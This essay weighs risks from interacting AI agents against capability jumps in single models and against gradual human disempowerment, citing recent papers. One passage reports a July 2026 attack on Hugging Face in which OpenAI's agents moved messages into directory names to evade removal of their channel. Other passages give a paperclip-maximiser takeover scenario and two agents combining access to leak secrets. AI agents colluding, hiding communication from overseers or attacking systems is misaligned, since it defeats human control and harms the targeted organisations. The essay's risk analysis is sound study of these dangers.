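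Analysts usually combine likelihood and severity by multiplying them. Suppose a market failure has a 50% chance of happening this year and would cost $1 billion, while an attack has a 0.1% chance and would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss is $500 million from the market failure and $1 billion from the attack, so the attack is the bigger risk even though it is much less likely. If the chance of the attack were 0.04%, the market failure would be the bigger risk. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented attack precisely enough to distinguish 0.1% from 0.04%, so people with the same evidence can disagree about which risk is bigger.

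Multiplying also works badly for irreversible losses. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) uses *existential risk* to mean the possibility of human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Someone who cares most about avoiding such an outcome will rank dangers mainly by their worst case.

The fact that people neglect a risk is weak evidence of how dangerous it is. A researcher can believe that capability jumps are the greater threat and still choose to study interaction between agents, because far more people already work on capabilities.

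### The argument for interaction

The argument for giving priority to interaction has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI agents will increasingly deal with one another.
2. Agents that are each safe alone may be unsafe as a group.
3. Harm to a whole system spreads through interaction.
4. Researchers and regulators should therefore shift their attention from single models to populations.

Hammond and colleagues give the most detailed version of this argument. They sort the failures into three kinds: agents with the same goal fail to work together, agents with different goals come into conflict, or agents cooperate where people want them to compete. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, warn that a population of agents can behave unpredictably even if each agent is aligned (acts as people intend). Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, writes that the question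 of whether a single model behaves well is "the wrong size" for a world where agents bargain with each other. None of them wants developers to stop making individual agents safer.

When Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025, groups of advanced agents were rare, and many of them worked in controlled places such as automated warehouses. Agents belonging to different people now share resources in everyday tasks. *Worse Together* (2026) cites a projection that the coding agent Claude Code will write over 20% of public code changes on the code-sharing site GitHub by the end of 2026. Coding agents working for different people can compete for the same computers and wait in the same queues to add their changes to a project. Several people's agents can also add food to one shared DoorDash order.

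Baronchelli describes a week-long market that Anthropic ran in December 2025, in which Claude agents bought and sold things for 69 employees without human help. Some runs randomly assigned each person a stronger or a weaker model. The same broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when the stronger model represented the seller and $38 when the weaker one did. People with the weaker model did worse overall but rated their deals about as fair as the others did, since they never saw what the stronger model would have got them.

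The safest premise is therefore that agents will increasingly deal with each other. How closely those dealings will connect with the rest of the economy is less certain. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect that, by default, a large, unplanned market of agents will form with no barrier between it and ordinary business. They add that no single company or government can decide how open this market will be, because that depends on what all the others do.

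*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that safe agents can form an unsafe group. It constructs the smallest possible case, in which two abilities together unlock a third, forbidden one. Suppose one agent can read a company's secret files but can't send anything outside the company, and another can send messages outside but can't read the files. Neither can leak a secret alone, but they can together if the first can pass text to the second. A tester who checks each agent separately won't find the problem.

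*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) also proves that safe agents can be unsafe together, and that no general method can verify whether a single agent is safe. Suppose that an agent runs some program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one next. To predict whether this agent is safe, a tester has to predict whether the first program will finish, and no method can do that for every program. Limits on the agent's memory and running time make prediction possible in principle, but it remains impractical in general. Single agents therefore lack a safety guarantee, just as groups do. Deciding what to look at first requires knowing how often groups of safe agents cause harm, which a proof can't establish.

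Much of the evidence on that question comes from toy games where agents picked letters, fished in an imaginary lake or set prices in a simulated market. Darius and colleagues identified many of their risks from two scenarios they wrote, about a power grid and a welfare system. In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) list many ways groups of language models might fail, but they call the list conceptual and leave the experiments for later.

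The real cases are also imperfect evidence. The programs in the 2010 flash crash and at the German petrol stations were far simpler than today's agents. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did involve advanced agents, but Baronchelli's *AI: the swarm is here* (2026) points out that OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse to help with hacking for that test. The attack was therefore not a case of agents that were safe alone becoming unsafe together.

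Bariach and Law's main illustration has a similar weakness. The captains of a hundred fishing boats hear a warning that whales are near. Ninety turn back, and the ten who carry on come home with a full catch, so fewer captains may turn back next time. The trouble starts with the ten who ignored the warning. The example shows how badly behaved agents can profit from others' restraint and weaken it. That is a good reason to study populations, since real ones will contain some bad members, but it does not show that a hundred well-behaved captains would do any damage.

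*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that safety depends on how agents are connected and the order in which they speak, not on the size or alignment of the models. It reports that changing only the speaking order of agents with the same rules changed the outcome greatly. This is good evidence that the order can matter, but not that the model doesn't. In Dhayalkar's experiments, changing the model affected a group's final beliefs far more than changing the network did.

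Systemic harm spreads through interaction almost by definition, but the interaction need not be between AI agents. If one very capable agent shut down a power station, the failure could spread through the grid without a second agent. This is a reason to study how society's systems depend on each other, even for someone who worries mostly about capability.

Critics can also point out that past flash crashes were brief. The companies whose shares fell in 2010 still had the same factories and customers, so buyers had good reason to return. A short crash does lasting damage only if somebody acts on the wrong price before it recovers. For example, a lender's program might call in a loan to a company whose shares had just collapsed, and the company might go bankrupt over a price that was wrong for ten minutes. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a crash in an open market of agents could spill over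 into the real economy. They suggest partial barriers between that market and the real economy, such as a separate currency for agents.

Institutions can adapt too, as American regulators did when they introduced trading pauses within weeks of the 2010 crash. They acted quickly because everyone had seen the crash. If pricing programs learn to keep prices high, people may not notice for years. Companies may also use agents to monitor other agents, and Bisconti and colleagues warn that supervisors built on the same kind of model as the agents they supervise can share their errors.

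The argument is strongest as a claim that the risks of interaction are neglected. Hammond and colleagues called them "systematically underappreciated and understudied", and the main AI laws and company safety tests still focus mostly on what a single model can do. This has begun to change. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes "multi-agent stability" among its principles and advises organisations to test how agents behave together even if each has passed its own safety tests.

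### The argument for capability

The argument for giving priority to capability also has three premises:

1. Catastrophic harm requires abilities that ordinary programs lack.
2. A capability jump leaves no time to prepare.
3. A population is dangerous only if its members are capable.
4. Researchers and regulators should therefore look first for new abilities in single models.

Kasirzadeh summarizes the best-known version, although she thinks it is incomplete. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal gives a system a reason to protect itself and acquire resources. In his thought experiment, a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than people, aims to make as many paperclips as possible. It gets rid of people because they might switch it off and it can use what they are made of. The philosopher Toby Ord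 describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event.

Kasirzadeh also explains why such a system would be so hard to stop. Energy, manufacturing and communications depend on each other, so controlling one helps the system control the rest, and each gain in computing power makes the next easier. The scenario needs only one AI agent, but it still relies on connections between human-built systems.

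Simple programs have already done widespread damage. *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026) describes how a graduate student named Robert Morris released a small program on 2 November 1988 that copied itself from computer to computer. Within a day it had infected about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet at the time, and many failed under the load. The trading programs involved in the flash crash of May 2010 were also simple.

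However, both the internet and the stock market recovered. Designing a new pathogen or breaking into a well-defended network takes skill, so the premise about abilities is more convincing for the worst harms than for harm in general. Even for the worst harms, the damage depends on what a program can reach as well as on how capable it is. Most businesses and households were not online in 1988, so a program that disabled a tenth of today's internet would do far more harm than Morris's did, even if it were no more capable.

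Defenders usually have some time to respond to a capability jump. After the jump to Claude Mythos Preview, organisations had some time to repair their software because Anthropic noticed the model's skill at hacking early and restricted access. Defenders would have much less time if a developer released a similar model to everyone at once or failed to notice what it could do.

A population of agents might jump in capability even if none of its members does. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers how *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear in a group of more limited agents. In its example, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends, and a fourth assigns the work and writes the report. None of them could have produced the report alone.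 If agents with enough different skills were already in use, a better program for dividing work between them could suddenly make the group more capable. Tests of the individual models would not detect this change. The paper therefore suggests watching for groups that regularly solve problems no member can solve alone.

The hypothesis that general ability will appear first in a group of agents has become less likely in one respect. Part of the evidence for it was that most models could not complete software tasks that take people longer than three hours, and the best models have since passed that limit. The more one model can do, the less reason there is to expect a group to reach general ability first. The fourfold division of labour might also be unnecessary if a single agent had the same tools.

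Populations of simple agents can cause crashes and high prices, as pairs of small pricing programs have shown. It is more plausible that attacks require capable agents. In Baronchelli's account of the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents first left each other messages in a software repository. When OpenAI removed that channel, the agents made another by using directory names as messages, which simple trading programs could not have done.

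A commenter in the online discussion *No amount of cooperation philosophy is going to save us* goes further and attributes the whole attack to the agents' individual goals, saying that each put its task ahead of obeying the law. That may explain why the agents attacked, but not how they succeeded. According to Baronchelli, once one agent had found a way in, others could use it. Either better-behaved agents or better barriers between agents might have prevented the attack.

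The case for capability is therefore stronger if the standard is how bad the worst outcome could be. It is less clear that single models should come first, because a capable model can do more damage when its copies work together, and more capable agents can worsen a group's results even when nobody intends an attack.

### Harm that builds up without a jump

Kasirzadeh's main objection to the capability argument is that a catastrophe need not begin with one extraordinary system. She distinguishes *decisive* risk, which comes from an abrupt, large-scale event such as the actions of a superintelligence, from *accumulative* risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until another event causes an irreversible collapse.

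She illustrates the accumulative route with an imagined world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated news has made public debate almost impossible, and mass surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable markets, and riots follow. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

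A fairly ordinary shock can cause a collapse if earlier disruptions have weakened a society. Suppose a society can withstand a shock of size 100, and each unresolved disruption lowers this limit by 10. A shock of size 50 does no lasting damage at first. After six disruptions the limit is 40, and the same shock causes a collapse. An investigator who looked only at the final shock would miss the disruptions that lowered the limit.

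The scenario requires capable AI, but not a capability jump. It includes cyberattacks more sophisticated than any before and AI tools that help small laboratories design deadlier diseases. It also depends on interaction, though mostly between economies, governments and the public. Automated trading systems that react to each other are only one of its causes.

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity by pointing out that today's world is far more connected. She cites the COVID-19 pandemic, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread across the world quickly, but most of what it disrupted recovered, so it gives little reason to think the damage would be permanent.

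Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who see their jobs or freedoms disappearing can strike, vote, protest and pass laws. In the arithmetic above, if institutions repaired 10 units of damage between disruptions, the limit would never fall far and the collapse would not happen. Kasirzadeh and Jedlička therefore disagree about whether societies repair damage faster than AI causes it, and neither measures this.

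Resistance itself could also cause trouble. Jedlička compares the expectation of powerful AI to a false rumour that sets off a bank run. Conflict over AI could likewise break out before the technology people fear exists. People's expectation of a capability jump could be enough to cause such a crisis, even if neither kind of emergence had occurred in AI.

Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI for decisive risks, much like the international control of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she recommends many separate bodies that monitor their own sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do. In her scenario, a central body that tested only the most advanced models would probably have missed most of the damage that came before the blackouts.

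### Institutions that stop depending on people

Market crashes and blackouts are mainly systemic risks. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) offers a better test for structural risk. It argues that people could permanently lose their influence over society without a sudden leap in AI and without any AI system trying to take power.

The argument starts with why institutions serve people. One reason is that people deliberately influence them, such as by voting and choosing what to buy. Another is that institutions depend on people, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can do the work of all these people better or more cheaply, institutions can prosper without them and have less reason to look after them.

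Suppose a government gets 60% of its income from taxes on work. A general strike threatens that income, so the government has to listen to the strikers. If AI reduces the share to 10% and the government taxes the profits of AI companies instead, it can wait for the strike to end. AI could also replace the police officers and soldiers who might have refused an order to break up the strike.

Kulveit and colleagues find a partial precedent in *rentier states*, countries whose governments rely on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. Such governments tend to be less accountable to the public. But this outcome doesn't seem inevitable, since Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

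Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another can move the problem instead of solving it. If the state shares out the wealth that AI creates, for instance, people who live on its payments have lost their economic leverage over the government and depend on it for income. Competition also makes it harder to refuse AI altogether, because a company or country that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't.

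This mechanism requires AI capable enough to eventually be a better choice than people for most kinds of work, but it doesn't require a capability jump. Even if new abilities appeared suddenly, total employment could decline smoothly if they affected different occupations at different times. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) likewise describes a loss of control that requires no sudden jumps, but sets it around 2049, after AGI has arrived.

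It doesn't need interaction between AI agents either. A ruler who replaced a country's workers, soldiers and officials with a single AI system would no longer depend on its people. A similar loss can start between one person and one chatbot. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a version of this process in which the relationship itself produces a single AI adviser's influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in real use of language models, such as distorted beliefs or value judgements that aren't the user's own. It doesn't treat reliance on AI as harmful in itself, and it describes the loss in Kulveit and colleagues' work as more permanent and pervasive.

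The mechanism does usually need interaction between companies, governments and voters. Nobody has to want the final result, and each decision to use AI can be sensible for whoever makes it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as a risk with many agents and no single defining event. If companies and governments count as agents, gradual loss of control is an emergent pattern. But it would not appear in a test of AI agents, even thousands of them together, unless the test also included the institutions that use them.

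The risk is structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, because one company keeping its human staff would hardly change it. Making each AI system do exactly what its owner wants would not remove the risk either, though control might then pass to a small group of people instead of everyone losing it.

In the online discussion *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors describes the main uncertainty, which is whether problems that require everyone to cooperate become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. The example is an arms race in which each side has its own AI diplomat. Better diplomats might find an agreement that people had missed, or cleverer ways to threaten each other. Contracts that enforced themselves made agents cooperate in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, but countries in an arms race have no equally reliable way to enforce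 them.

Gradual disempowerment would be unusually hard to recognise, because the economy could still be growing and elections still taking place. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls disempowerment permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it, and the second loss may become clear only when people try to regain influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and whether laws have become too complex for people to understand, none of which involves testing a model or a group of agents.

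### Four risks compared

The effects of interaction between agents are often harder to predict than a new skill in a single model, because tests of single models miss them. A crash is obvious once it starts, but high prices that programs have learned to set, or a gradual loss of human influence, can continue for years while every company and program appears to be working normally.

Interactions between AI agents are already causing crashes and may be raising prices, so they seem the more likely source of harm and, for now, the more neglected one. A single attack seems likely to be more severe if it comes from a capability jump in one model. Loss of human influence could be as bad as any attack, and policymakers who monitor only capability jumps and interactions between agents could miss it.

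| Risk | Does it depend on interaction between AI agents? | Does it depend on advanced ability or a capability jump? | Main reason for concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market crash | Yes, when programs react to each other's trades | No | Likely to happen again, though past flash crashes were brief |
| Learned high prices | Yes, because the same program charges less with a different competitor | No | Hard to detect, and costly to customers for as long as it lasts |
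| New weapon-relevant skill | No, though a group may use the skill more effectively | It needs advanced ability; a jump shortens the warning | Could kill many people in one attack |
| Loss of human influence | No, but competition between companies and between states drives it | It needs high ability in most kinds of work, but no jump | Could become permanent before people recognise it |
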